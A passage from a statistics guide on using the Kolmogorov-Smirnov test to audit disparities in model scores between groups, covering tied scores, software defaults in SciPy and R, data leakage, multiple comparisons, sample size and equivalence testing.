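The words "at least as large" matter because a statistic computed from tied scores can take only a few values, so many relabellings can equal the observed gap exactly. For the ten ratings, 71% of relabellings give a gap of 0.4 or more, but fewer than 5% give a gap of more than 0.4. A program that counted only the larger gaps would report a significant difference despite almost no evidence of one. Rounding error can cause the same mistake, because 0.8 − 0.2 and 0.6 may differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Comparing the whole numbers |i ×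 n − j × m| avoids this.

### How much the ties matter

The error depends on how many cases share each score. The table gives the approximate large-sample false-positive rate of a KS test that uses the 1.358 critical value, which is meant to give a 5% rate.

| Scores | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| No ties | 5% |
| 100 equally common values | a little under 4% |
| Five equally common ratings | about 1% |
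| Yes or no, half of them yes | 0.7% |
| Yes or no, 10% of them yes | 0.0006% |

Rounding probabilities to two decimals distorts the p-value only slightly if the scores are spread over the whole range. The distortion is much larger if a model gives most cases a score of 0.00 or 0.01, because most of the sample is then tied at one of two values.

The test's low false-positive rate comes with a loss of power. For a yes-or-no output, the KS statistic is the absolute difference between the two groups' shares of yeses. The standard test for two proportions divides this difference by √(p(1 − p)) × √((m + n)/(mn)), where p is the share of yeses in the pooled sample, and rejects at the 5% level if the result is above 1.96. Because √(p(1 − p)) is at most 0.5, the critical difference is at most 0.98 × √((m + n)/(mn)). The KS critical value is at least 39% larger, and more than twice as large if only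 10% of the answers are yes.

Suppose a lender approves 50% of 500 applicants in group A and 43% of 500 in group B. The KS formula gives a p-value of 0.17, while the test for proportions gives 0.03. The permutation version of the KS test avoids this inflated p-value. When the two groups are the same size, it gives the same p-value for a yes-or-no output as Fisher's exact test, the usual small-sample test for two proportions.

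#### Survey answers from a language model

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer 498 contentious survey questions as a member of a given demographic group would, and compared its answers with those of real members of the group. They numbered the answer options so they could apply the KS test, which produced many ties, but used the critical value for scores without ties. They also ran a permutation test on a chi-squared-style statistic, which compares how often each option occurs.

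Both tests found widespread differences, and the permutation test rejected the null hypothesis for at least 75% of the questions in every demographic group. On the questions where people's answers varied least, the KS test found a difference for only about 20% of the demographic groups, compared with about 35% for the permutation test. Ties probably explain part of this gap, because the KS test is most conservative when most people choose the same option. Ties therefore don't cast doubt on the KS test's many rejections, but its failures to find a difference are only weak evidence that none exists.

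Hong and colleagues object to the Wasserstein distance for such data because options often have no natural distance between them. The KS statistic has a related weakness because it depends on the order of the options. One of their questions lists options from "Very safe" to "Not at all safe", followed by "Refused", and moving "Refused" to the front could change D̂. The chi-squared-style statistic doesn't depend on the order.

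### A large-sample theory for tied scores

Programs that compute the permutation p-value with ties date from the 1990s. In *Efficient exact calculation of p-values ...* (August 2026), Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev supplied theory they considered missing. Without ties, the p-value is the same whether one holds the pooled scores fixed or imagines drawing new ones. With ties, the p-value for new draws depends on the unknown distribution of the scores, so nobody can compute it directly. The paper proves that, for any distribution, the difference between the two critical values of the rescaled statistic shrinks to zero as both groups grow in a fixed ratio. If the populations differ, the permutation critical value approaches the one for two samples drawn from a mixture of both.

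The permutation test is valid without this theorem, because if the null hypothesis holds and the cases are independent, every relabelling of the pooled scores is equally likely at any sample size. The false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the threshold. The theorem shows that little is lost by holding the scores fixed. A similar result already existed for the ordinary KS statistic, but this one also covers versions that weight some parts of the score range more heavily.

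The paper also derives a large-sample formula that allows for ties, to replace Smirnov's. It uses the share of the pooled sample at each tied value. In the worked example, which comes from reinsurance, half of the pooled sample is tied at the lowest value and a fifth at the highest, with no ties in between. A model that cuts its scores off at 0 and 1 would produce the same pattern. For a rescaled statistic of x = 1, Smirnov's formula gives a p-value of 0.27 and the new one gives 0.1745.

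Dimitrova and colleagues compared the new formula with exact p-values for groups of various sizes. With 2,500 cases in total, the two p-values differed by 2% to 4%, and with 40,000 or more by less than 1%. The exact calculation was about as fast as the formula at 90,000 cases, but took 114 to 266 times as long at a million. For a yes-or-no output, the formula reduces to the test for two proportions.

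The new formula is most practical when few values are tied. For purely discrete scores, it needs an integral with one dimension fewer than the number of distinct values. That means four dimensions for ratings from 1 to 5, but 100 for probabilities rounded to two decimals. Exact counting or shuffling is easier in that case. The paper's version of Viehmann's recurrence misprints the second weight as i/(i + j) instead of j/(i + j).

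### What SciPy and R do

Most analysts leave the choice of method to their software, and the two most common free tools choose differently. SciPy's *ks_2samp*, the usual function in Python, assumes continuous scores. By default it attempts an exact p-value if both groups have fewer than 10,000 cases and uses a large-sample approximation otherwise. It computes D̂ correctly when there are ties, but its exact p-value comes from the count that ignores them, and it gives no warning. Since SciPy adopted Viehmann's recurrence in 2021, its exact p-values can be smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶, the limit its documentation still gives because of the subtraction from 1.

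The equivalent function in R, a programming language for statistics, is ks.test. According to the R Project's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Tests*, it computes an exact p-value, which allows for ties, if the product of the two group sizes is below 10,000. This limit is much lower than SciPy's. Two groups of 100 reach it, so they get Smirnov's approximation, which ignores ties.

An example on R's help page compares five scores (1, 2, 2, 3, 3) with seven (1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6). D̂ is 3/7, and R's p-value is 8/33, or 0.24. SciPy's method gives 6/11, or 0.55, for the same data.

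Older versions of R's `ks.test()` warned that it could not compute correct p-values with ties, as the R Project's earlier code shows. Koncevičius (2023), in *Confusion about ks.test() handling of ties and exact vs approximate results*, reported that tied data no longer triggered a warning unless he turned the exact method off. So in R, a warning about ties now means that the p-value is approximate, and no warning means that the function has allowed for them. In SciPy, the absence of a warning doesn't show whether the p-value allows for ties.

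R users with larger tied samples can request the exact method or a simulated p-value, which by default uses 2,000 random relabellings. With 2,000 relabellings, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.005. In Python, SciPy's general-purpose permutation test can also simulate the p-value if the user supplies the KS statistic.

Dimitrova and colleagues compared nineteen implementations of the two-sample test with their own R function, KS2sample, which allows for ties. They used a slow, arbitrarily precise calculation as the benchmark. KS2sample gave at least 14 correct digits for up to 100,000 cases in total. Only psmirnov, which R's ks.test uses to compute p-values, was as accurate, and it was 1.8 to 900 times slower. An audit doesn't require 14 correct digits, so for most users the speed matters more. KS2sample is fast enough to make exact p-values that allow for ties practical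 for groups of tens of thousands, where both SciPy and R switch to an approximation by default.

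## Why should the data be held out?

These p-values, whether exact, simulated or approximate, assume that the cases are independent draws. A trained model turns each case into a score. If the developer fixes the model before an analyst draws new cases independently, each score depends only on its own case, so the scores are independent too.

Training cases break the KS test's assumption that scores are independent, because they helped to shape the model. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, gives the example of a model that predicts which households will be poor. If households 1 and 2 were both in the training data, the model's errors on them are dependent, and the usual theorems about averages no longer apply. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, makes the same point about bounds on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. A second and often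 larger problem for the KS test is that the model has already seen the right answer for each training case, so its scores on those cases follow a different distribution from its scores on new ones.

### Memorization can look like a group difference

Suppose a lender's model has memorized its training cases, half of which defaulted. It gives the defaulters scores spread evenly between 0.9 and 1 and everyone else scores between 0 and 0.1. Its scores for new applicants are much less certain, spread evenly from 0 to 1. This is true of both groups, so the model treats them alike.

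An analyst takes group A's scores from the training file and group B's from last month's applications. At a score of 0.1, the CDF is 0.5 for group A and 0.1 for group B. At 0.9, it is 0.5 for group A and 0.9 for group B. The KS distance is 0.4, which has a p-value of about 0.0006 with 50 cases in each group. The analyst would report a difference between the groups, but the gap comes from the model memorizing group A's cases. Both averages are 0.5, so comparing means would not raise the false alarm. The same mistake can happen when a developer trains a model on one hospital's records and then compares its scores on those records with its scores at a new hospital.

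Testing on the training data can hide a real difference between groups. In the earlier lending example, one group's scores range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other's from 0.2 to 0.8, so D is 1/3. A model could produce those scores on new cases but have memorized its training cases. If half of each group in the training data defaulted, both groups' training scores would form the same two clusters, and D̂ would be close to zero.

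Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) used this effect in *Déjà Vu* to find out whether a developer had trained an image classifier on data meant for evaluating it. Their score was the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. With 500 images, the KS distance between confidence distributions was enough to tell ImageNet's training images from its validation images, although both come from the same collection. They then added some validation images to the training data of two networks and used a KS test to compare the validation set with an untouched test set.

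| Validation images leaked per class | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value, ResNet-18 | 0.888 | 0.228 | 0.068 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| p-value, VGG-16 | 0.494 | 0.107 | 0.014 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The validation set has 50 images per class, so leaking five of them means 10% of the sample is memorized, and the gap is a tenth of what a fully memorized sample would show. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that the test cannot establish leakage at five images or fewer, although the p-value for five, 0.014, would pass the usual 5% threshold. With ten leaked images, a fifth of the set, the test clearly detects the leakage.

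### Adjusting and checking on the same cases

A model can also overfit to a fairness criterion. Feng and colleagues fit a predictor, then estimate each group's CDF to get the within-group ranks for their adjustment. Their theory assumes that the predictor comes from a separate sample, but in their experiments they ran both steps on the same training data to make full use of it. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't account for the resulting dependency. If the predictor overfits, its training scores are more extreme than its scores for new people, so the estimated ranks are wrong for them. If it overfits one group more than the other, some disparity remains after the adjustment.

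This reuse does not make their published results look better than they should, because they measured the KS distances on test cases that neither step had used. Measuring the distances on the cases used for the adjustment would hide its errors. With 100 cases in each group, the method gives the tenth-lowest A and the tenth-lowest B the same score, and does the same at every other rank, so D̂ is exactly zero however poor the adjustment is. For new people, the ranks are only estimates. Even with a predictor that does not overfit, the true KS distance left after the adjustment averages a little over 0.1 with 100 cases in each group and about 0.04 with 1,000.

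Parity does not depend on outcomes, so a separate sample for the adjustment can be easy to collect. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) fits the adjustment on an independent stream of cases without recorded outcomes. Its bounds on unfairness and excess prediction error shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of such cases, so halving them takes four times as many.

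#### The same problem in the one-sample test

This problem also arises when an analyst tests whether a sample comes from some normal distribution. The analyst has to estimate the mean and standard deviation, usually from the same sample. Fitting pulls the curve towards the data, so the largest gap is smaller than it would be against the true curve. In 1967 Hubert Lilliefors published a version of the test that allows for this.

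Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, used 2,000 simulated samples of 100 cases to measure the effect of testing a distribution on the same data used to fit it. At a 5% threshold, the test with the ordinary critical value rejected a true normal distribution 5.1% of the time when they specified the distribution in advance, and 0.0% of the time when they fitted it to the sample. The rate for a fitted exponential distribution was 0.7%. They corrected the test by drawing new samples from the fitted curve and refitting the curve to each one, which brought the rates to 4.4% for the normal and 5.2% for the exponential.

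Reusing data makes the test too lenient here, whereas in the lender's example it produced a false alarm. The direction of the error depends on the kind of fitting. Fitting a curve to a sample, or matching two groups to each other, narrows the measured gap, while training on only one of the two groups widens it.

### Choosing the comparison after looking

The KS test already allows for a search over cut-offs, because its p-value accounts for D̂ being the largest gap at any cut-off. An analyst loses this protection by finding the cut-off with the widest gap and then running an ordinary two-proportion test there on the same data. In large samples, when the groups don't differ, this gives a false positive at least 29% of the time instead of 5%.

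Choosing the group raises the same problem. If an auditor tests 26 separate groups at the 5% level and the model treats them all alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 74%. Reporting only the group with the smallest p-value hides the other 25 tests. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) examined 58 groups formed by combining race, gender and age in data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They think an audit of so many groups will inevitably find some disparity, and their method limits the expected share of flags that are false, here to 10%.

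Choosing a model on the test set can also bias the results. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks to measure this effect. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, then picked the best on either a validation set or the test set. Picking on the test set inflated accuracy for all 40 combinations of model and task. The inflation was mostly small compared with other sources of noise, such as the random split of the data, and the ranking of models barely changed as long as every model was selected the same way.

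That is reassuring about rankings but less so about p-values. A p-value depends on the size of a gap relative to sampling noise, so even a bias that is small next to that noise can shift it. Fregonara and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned elsewhere. A KS test between an old and a new model version has this flaw if the team tuned only the new one on the held-out cases.

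### Reusing one held-out set

Even a set that nobody trains on becomes less useful as held-out data if its results guide later decisions. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that once feedback from a test set influences the choice of model, the model and the test set are no longer independent, even if the cases stay secret.

When developers see each result before submitting the next model, the test set must grow with the number of models, k, to track the best score. With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to log k. If the number of criteria grows with log k, the required size can grow in proportion to √k. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. These rates come from a theorem about average scores, so they need not hold for KS distances, but a report that lists a separate gap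 for every group gives developers the same kind of detailed feedback.

They also attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then using the feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. When the benchmark released task-by-task results for any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When it released only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

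Ordinary use seems to do less damage. When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the models still ranked in nearly the same order, and Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a shift in the data. A review of more than a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions also found little severe overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses possible reasons, including that a prediction among many classes is harder to exploit than a yes-or-no one. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into the weakness they exploited.

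One way to keep reusing a held-out set is to reveal less about each test's result. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a procedure for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test each change on the same cases. The agent learns only whether a change passed, and the procedure divides the allowed error among all possible sequences of decisions. Applying this to a KS test would make it much less sensitive. Ten rounds of yes-or-no answers allow 1,023 possible tests, and dividing a 5% threshold equally among them raises the critical value by about 70%.

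### What a held-out set does not guarantee

Held-out cases are new to the model but not necessarily representative, because a random split can be unlucky. *AICO* (2025) calls this the "split lottery". If an analyst uses a KS test to compare the two parts of a random split on each of 20 inputs, on average one input will differ at the 5% level by chance. Even the standard split of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, failed a test for shift. An audit's conclusion can therefore depend on the random seed that made the split, which Fava counts among the main drawbacks of using a single split.

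Cases that look new can also overlap with the training data. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that 10.4% of the images in the full ImageNet collection were duplicates, and they removed them so that copies would not end up on both sides of a comparison. Splitting medical data by scan instead of by patient creates a similar overlap.

A random split can only reproduce the population it came from. If a hospital holds out 20% of its 2023 records, the test concerns that hospital's patients in 2023. The groups may look different in another city or after a change in referrals. Even careful attempts to collect similar data can give different results. For example, accuracy fell on new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets even though their makers had followed the original collection procedure. An auditor who wants to know about current users needs held-out cases from them.

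### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to fix the groups, the model version, the threshold and any single cut-off of interest before making the comparison. This uses no data, but if the analyst then finds a gap they hadn't planned to test for, they have to treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new cases.

A three-way split leaves more room for exploration. *TMVA*, the manual of a machine-learning toolkit for particle physicists, says that proper training and validation require three independent data sets. One part is used to fit the model, another to choose settings and adjustments, and the last is kept for the final test. This makes the test set smaller. If only 200 of 1,000 cases per group remain for the test, the critical value at the 5% level rises from 0.061 to 0.136.

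Holding out data also works for choosing which comparisons to test. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) uses a planning sample to pick promising outcomes, then tests only those on a separate analysis sample, correcting for the number tested. It simulates different split sizes and chooses the one that gives the most power. Differences missed in the planning sample are not tested.

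Correcting for several comparisons uses all the cases but requires stronger evidence to flag a group. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 26 groups, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0019, which raises the critical value of the KS test by 37%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/26, and flags every group up to that rank. This limits the expected share of false flags among all flags to 5% if the tests are independent.

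Neither correction can fix p-values that are already wrong. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated audits of 26 groups and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to four tests. Two of the tests still produced far too many false flags at the group sizes the paper considered.

#### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting gives every case a score from a model that did not train on it, so the analyst does not have to give up any cases. The analyst divides the data into, say, five folds, trains five models, each on a different four of the folds, and uses each model to score the remaining fold.

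Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, compared five-fold cross-fitting with a single split. Their test checks whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match the true ones. It generates a second set of labels from the predicted probabilities, then trains another model to tell the real labels from the generated ones. If this model were trained and tested on the same cases ("double dipping"), it could separate the two sets of labels even if they followed the same distribution. In 500 simulated data sets at each of three sample sizes, the false-positive rate was 4.4% to 5.4% with a single split and 3.6% to 5.2% with cross-fitting. Cross-fitting had more power at every size.

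The validity of swapping the roles of the two halves of the data and averaging the results depends on stability, meaning that replacing one training case barely changes the fitted model. Swapping also may not increase power. *T-Cal* (2022), a paper on testing calibration, reports that it did not significantly improve power over a single split.

Cross-fitting also evaluates the fold models on average, while an organisation usually deploys one model. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) cites a similar finding that cross-validation may estimate the average error over hypothetical training samples instead of the error of the model being evaluated. In a KS test on the pooled scores, a model that favours group A in one fold can cancel out one that favours group B in another. The pooled scores are also not independent, so the textbook p-value is not guaranteed to be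 valid.

A simple alternative is to run a separate KS test in each fold and apply the Bonferroni correction. *AICO* notes that more folds mean fewer test cases in each and a stricter threshold. With five folds, the gap in a fold must be about 2.7 times the critical value for a single 5% test on all the cases to be significant. An auditor of a model already in use doesn't need any of this if they can collect new cases, because the developer finalized the model before those cases were collected.

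## How do small and very large samples change the result?

The smaller the samples, the larger the gap between groups must be for the KS test to find a statistically significant difference. The test can therefore miss a real difference when held-out cases are scarce, as they often are, especially for small demographic groups. With very large samples, even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

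### The smallest significant gap

The table gives the critical value at the 5% level for several group sizes, using the earlier formula, 1.358 × √((m + n)/(mn)). The last column gives the true distance D that the test detects at least 80% of the time, which is always larger than the critical value.

| Cases in group A | Cases in group B | Smallest significant D̂ | D found at least 80% of the time |
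|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The critical value is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many cases. In small groups, D̂ can take only certain values, so the gap has to reach the first one at or above the critical value. With two groups of 50, D̂ is always a multiple of 0.02, and the smallest significant gap is 0.28. With two groups of 100, it is 0.20.

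The last row of the table shows a common situation, where an auditor has many cases from the majority and few from a minority. At any score t, the sampling variance of the gap is the sum of F(t)(1 − F(t))/m from group A and G(t)(1 − G(t))/n from group B. If the two CDFs are equal, this sum is F(t)(1 − F(t)) × (1/m + 1/n), where 1/m + 1/n equals (m + n)/(mn). Enlarging group B shrinks 1/n but doesn't change 1/m.

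The quantity mn/(m + n) is always less than the size of the smaller group. For groups of 10,000 and 100 it is 99, the same as for two groups of 198. Adding another 90,000 cases to the larger group would leave the critical value at 0.14, while adding 100 cases to the smaller one would lower it to 0.10. If the same 10,100 cases were split evenly, the critical value would be 0.027. These figures assume independent cases, and repeated cases from the same person reduce a group's effective size.

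### Planning a sample that can find a difference

A true difference must be larger than the critical value for the test to find it reliably. With 369 cases in each group, the critical value is 0.10. If the true D is also 0.10, the measured gap at the score where the CDFs are furthest apart is as likely to fall below the critical value as above it, so the test could miss the difference almost half the time.

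A better estimate requires knowing how D̂ varies when the groups really differ. Raghavachari worked this out in 1973 for continuous scores, and Cárcamo, Cuevas and Rodríguez (2019), in *Directional differentiability for supremum-type functionals*, extended the result to distributions of any kind, including those with ties. If the gap between the CDFs peaks at a single score, D̂ in large samples roughly follows a normal distribution centred on D. Its standard error is

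√(F(1 − F)/m + G(1 − G)/n)

with F and G taken at the peak. Since F(1 − F) is never more than 1/4, the standard error is at most half of √((m + n)/(mn)). A normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time, so D has to exceed the critical value by at most 0.42 × √((m + n)/(mn)). Adding the two parts gives 1.78 × √((m + n)/(mn)), the formula behind the last column of the table. For two equal groups, this means about 6.3/D² cases in each, or 633 for a D of 0.10 and 2,532 for a D of 0.05.

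Those numbers are enough for any shape of difference, but the test often needs fewer, because D̂ can also exceed the critical value away from the peak. A short simulation gives a more exact answer for a particular case:

1. Describe the smallest difference worth finding as two distributions of scores. One way is to take a large set of earlier scores for group A and alter a copy to stand for group B, for example by raising some of the scores, until the KS distance between the sets reaches the chosen value.
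2. Draw m scores at random from the first set and n from the second.
3. Run the KS test with the software and the treatment of ties planned for the real comparison, and record whether the p-value is at most 0.05.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times. The share of significant results estimates the power, with a standard error of about one percentage point when the power is near 80%.
5. Change m and n until the power reaches 80%.
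6. Draw both samples from the same set and repeat. The share of significant results should now be 5% or less.

Dowd ran simulations of this kind, with several thousand repetitions for each setting, and computed the p-values by resampling instead of from the large-sample formula. Resampling made the KS test substantially more powerful in small samples.

### Why D̂ overstates the distance

When the two groups' scores follow the same distribution, D is zero, but the average of D̂ in large samples is

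0.869 × √((m + n)/(mn))

With 100 cases in each group, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between two groups that a model treats identically averages about 0.12, which is a 12-percentage-point gap between their observed selection rates at some cut-off. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025), which uses the distance itself to measure change, notes that it converges to 0 for identical distributions only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

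At any cut-off fixed in advance, the difference between the empirical CDFs is correct on average. D̂ is too large on average because it is the largest gap over all cut-offs, which tends to occur where noise has widened the gap.

The excess is smaller when the groups really differ, because the true gap largely determines where the maximum falls. In the earlier lending example, where group B's scores were more spread out than group A's, D was 1/3. With 100 cases in each group, D̂ averages about 0.37, an excess of under 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the groups don't differ. Some excess remains because the gap peaks at two scores, 0.4 and 0.6, and D̂ takes whichever is larger in the sample. With only one peak, the excess would be even smaller.

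#### Other measures of disparity

Many measures of unfairness overstate disparities when groups are small. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of how much a model's accuracy, or a similar rate, varies between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group and the variance across groups. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, every measure overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. A model could therefore appear to have a bigger disparity by language, with 40 groups, than by age, with 15, even if the true disparities were equal.

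Lum and colleagues warn that such errors can lead developers to correct disparities that do not exist and lose accuracy for everyone. They tested this on a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The usual intervals for the variance in the true positive rate (the share of high earners the model identifies) excluded zero for both race and age, but the intervals included zero after a correction for bias.

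#### Ranking by D̂

Because the excess depends on sample size, ranking groups by raw D̂ favours groups with more data. If an auditor compares three groups with a reference group of 10,000, and the model treats them all alike, D̂ will average 0.012 for a group of 10,000, 0.029 for one of 1,000 and 0.087 for one of 100, so the smallest group will usually appear the worst treated.

Sample size can also mislead a buyer comparing models. Suppose one developer reports D̂ from 500 cases per group and another from 5,000. Even if each model's outputs have the same distribution in both groups, D̂ will average 0.055 for the first model and 0.017 for the second. Reporting the largest D̂ over many pairs of groups inflates it further, since each pair is another chance for noise to produce a large gap.

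### Corrections and their limits

Subtracting the expected excess, 0.869 × √((m + n)/(mn)), from D̂ works when the groups' output distributions are identical but removes too much when they differ. In the lending example, it would lower an average D̂ of 0.37 to 0.25, well below the true value of 1/3.

Another method estimates the excess from the data. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, split each group in half and measure the distance between the halves. Both halves come from the same population, so any distance between them is noise. For their own distance measure, they prove that the average excess is at most the sum of the two groups' average half-to-half distances. The proof uses properties that the KS distance shares, so the limit also holds for D̂, but it is loose. With 100 cases in each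 group, the two half-to-half distances add up to about 0.33 on average, nearly three times the excess for identical groups.

*A Statistical Distance Derived From The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (2017) proposes dividing D̂ by √((m + n)/(mn)) and calls the result c′. For identical groups, c′ averages about 0.87 at any large sample size. But when the true distance D is above zero, c′ keeps growing with the number of cases. If D is 0.05, c′ is about 3.5 with 10,000 cases per group and about 35 with a million. Ranking by c′ therefore penalizes large samples, because c′ measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size.

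The simplest remedy for rankings is to use the same number of cases for every group or model. For example, an auditor can repeatedly draw 500 cases from each and average the D̂ values. Every group that matches the reference then has the same expected excess. But large groups lose precision, and differences between the small groups remain as noisy as before.

An interval around D̂ would show this noise, but the usual bootstrap, which resamples the cases and recomputes the statistic, can be badly wrong because resampling adds more noise to that already in the sample. Lum and colleagues measured how often 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value. When all groups had the same true performance, the intervals never did, even with each estimate corrected for the noise in the original sample. With a correction for the resampling noise as well, they contained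 it more than 99% of the time, and 93% to 95% of the time when the groups really differed. The correction formula applies to a variance and has no direct counterpart for D̂. A bootstrap interval for D has a similar flaw, since resampled groups almost never have identical empirical CDFs, so the interval will almost never include zero.

### A non-significant result is not evidence of equality

Small samples make differences look larger but also make them harder to confirm. With ten cases in each group, D̂ has to reach 0.7 to be significant. If the true distributions were those in the lending example, where D is 1/3, about 92% of audits this size would find no significant difference.

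A test of equality limits the false-positive rate but not how often it misses a real difference. A high p-value alone therefore can't show whether the groups are alike or the sample is too small to reveal a difference. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, and Hore and Barber both start from this problem.

If a model passes an audit whenever the KS test finds no significant difference, developers have an incentive to test few cases, since that is the easiest way to pass.

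### Trivial gaps in large samples

Two real groups almost never have exactly the same distribution of scores, so with a large enough sample the test will reject equality. Liu and Gandy give this as their second reason for not relying on tests of equality.

If two groups of 10,000 cases have a D̂ of 0.03, multiplying 0.03 by √5,000 gives 2.12, and Smirnov's formula gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The groups almost certainly differ, but their measured selection rates differ by at most three percentage points at any cut-off, such as 50% against 53%. That difference may be unimportant if a clinic uses the scores to decide whom to phone first, but important if a lender uses them for a million applications.

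Two groups of 100 with a D̂ of 0.30 give the same p-value, because √50 × 0.30 is also 2.12. The gap is ten times as large and the samples are a hundredth of the size, so the evidence that D is above zero is equally strong. Readers can't tell these two audits apart from the p-value alone, so a report should also give D̂, the group sizes and a range of plausible values for D.

### Reversing the burden of proof

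In an equivalence test, the auditor first chooses a tolerance, θ, the smallest distance that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the groups differ by at least that much (D ≥ θ), and the auditor concludes that they are equivalent only if the test rejects it. A small sample therefore makes the test harder to pass. At the 5% level, the auditor will wrongly conclude that groups with D ≥ θ are equivalent at most 5% of the time. The method comes from drug research, where companies have to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one.

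To run the test, the auditor calculates an upper confidence limit, which is at least as large as D in 95% of samples, and declares the groups equivalent if the limit is below θ.

#### An upper limit for D

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one such limit. It bounds how far an empirical CDF can stray from the true one. For m independent cases and any ε,

P(sup|F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

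This holds for any distribution and any sample size. Setting the right side to 0.025 gives ε = 1.48/√m. The same holds for group B with n in place of m, so both empirical CDFs are within their margins at least 95% of the time. Underwood and Paillusson (2024), in *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions*, show that D̂ and D cannot differ by more than the two errors combined. Therefore, with at least 95% confidence,

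D ≤ D̂ + 1.48/√m + 1.48/√n

For two groups of 10,000 cases and a D̂ of 0.03, each group's margin is 0.0148 and the upper limit is about 0.06, so the auditor cannot declare equivalence at a tolerance of 0.05. With 25,000 cases in each group and the same D̂, the upper limit is 0.049, which is low enough to declare equivalence.

Wei and Dudley (2011) had already proved a two-sample version of the inequality in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*. If two groups of equal size n share one continuous distribution, the p-value is at most 2e^(−nD̂²) whenever n is 458 or more. This guarantees the p-value of 0.0002 in the example. It cannot give an upper limit for D, because it assumes that D is zero.

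Adding the two margins gives a looser bound than necessary, since the two samples rarely both deviate that much in opposite directions. Underwood and Paillusson derive a tighter bound, which puts D within about 0.023 of D̂ for groups of 10,000. In the example, D is then between 0.007 and 0.053, so the true distance could be less than one percentage point or more than five, even though the p-value is 0.0002.

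An equivalence test needs only the upper end of this range. Hore and Barber's upper limit for their own distance depends on two facts that are also true of D̂. The first is that D̂ is on average at least as large as D. The second is that replacing one case changes D̂ by at most 1/m or 1/n, so D̂ rarely falls far below its average. Applied to the KS distance, their argument gives

D ≤ D̂ + 1.22 × √((m + n)/(mn))

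with 95% confidence at any sample size. All three limits below assume a D̂ of 0.03.

| Upper limit for D | 10,000 per group | 25,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate margins | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| Underwood and Paillusson | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Hore and Barber's argument | 0.047 | 0.041 |

With 10,000 cases per group and a tolerance of 0.05, the model fails under the first two methods and passes under the third. All three methods are valid, but an auditor who tries each and reports the one that passes loses the 95% guarantee, so the auditor has to choose the method before seeing the data.

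#### An earlier test with a tolerance

*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2020) also presents a test of whether D is below a tolerance θ. The confidence in the verdict is approximately 1 − 2e^(−2x²), where x is |D̂ − θ| × √(mn/(m + n)). In the running example this gives 96% confidence that D is below 0.05. The paper uses the test to check whether a neural network could replace a conventional lane-keeping controller for a car. It compares how long the car took to settle under each. The larger networks matched the conventional controller, but a small one did not. In a comparison of two engine models, D̂ was almost 1, and 8 to 39 samples were enough to show that the models differed.

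The method's formula assumes that the sampling noise follows the same distribution whether or not the groups differ, which is not true in general. The method also keeps drawing cases until the confidence is high enough, and each new check adds another chance of a wrong verdict. Fixing the number of cases in advance avoids the problem of repeated checking.

#### Three possible verdicts
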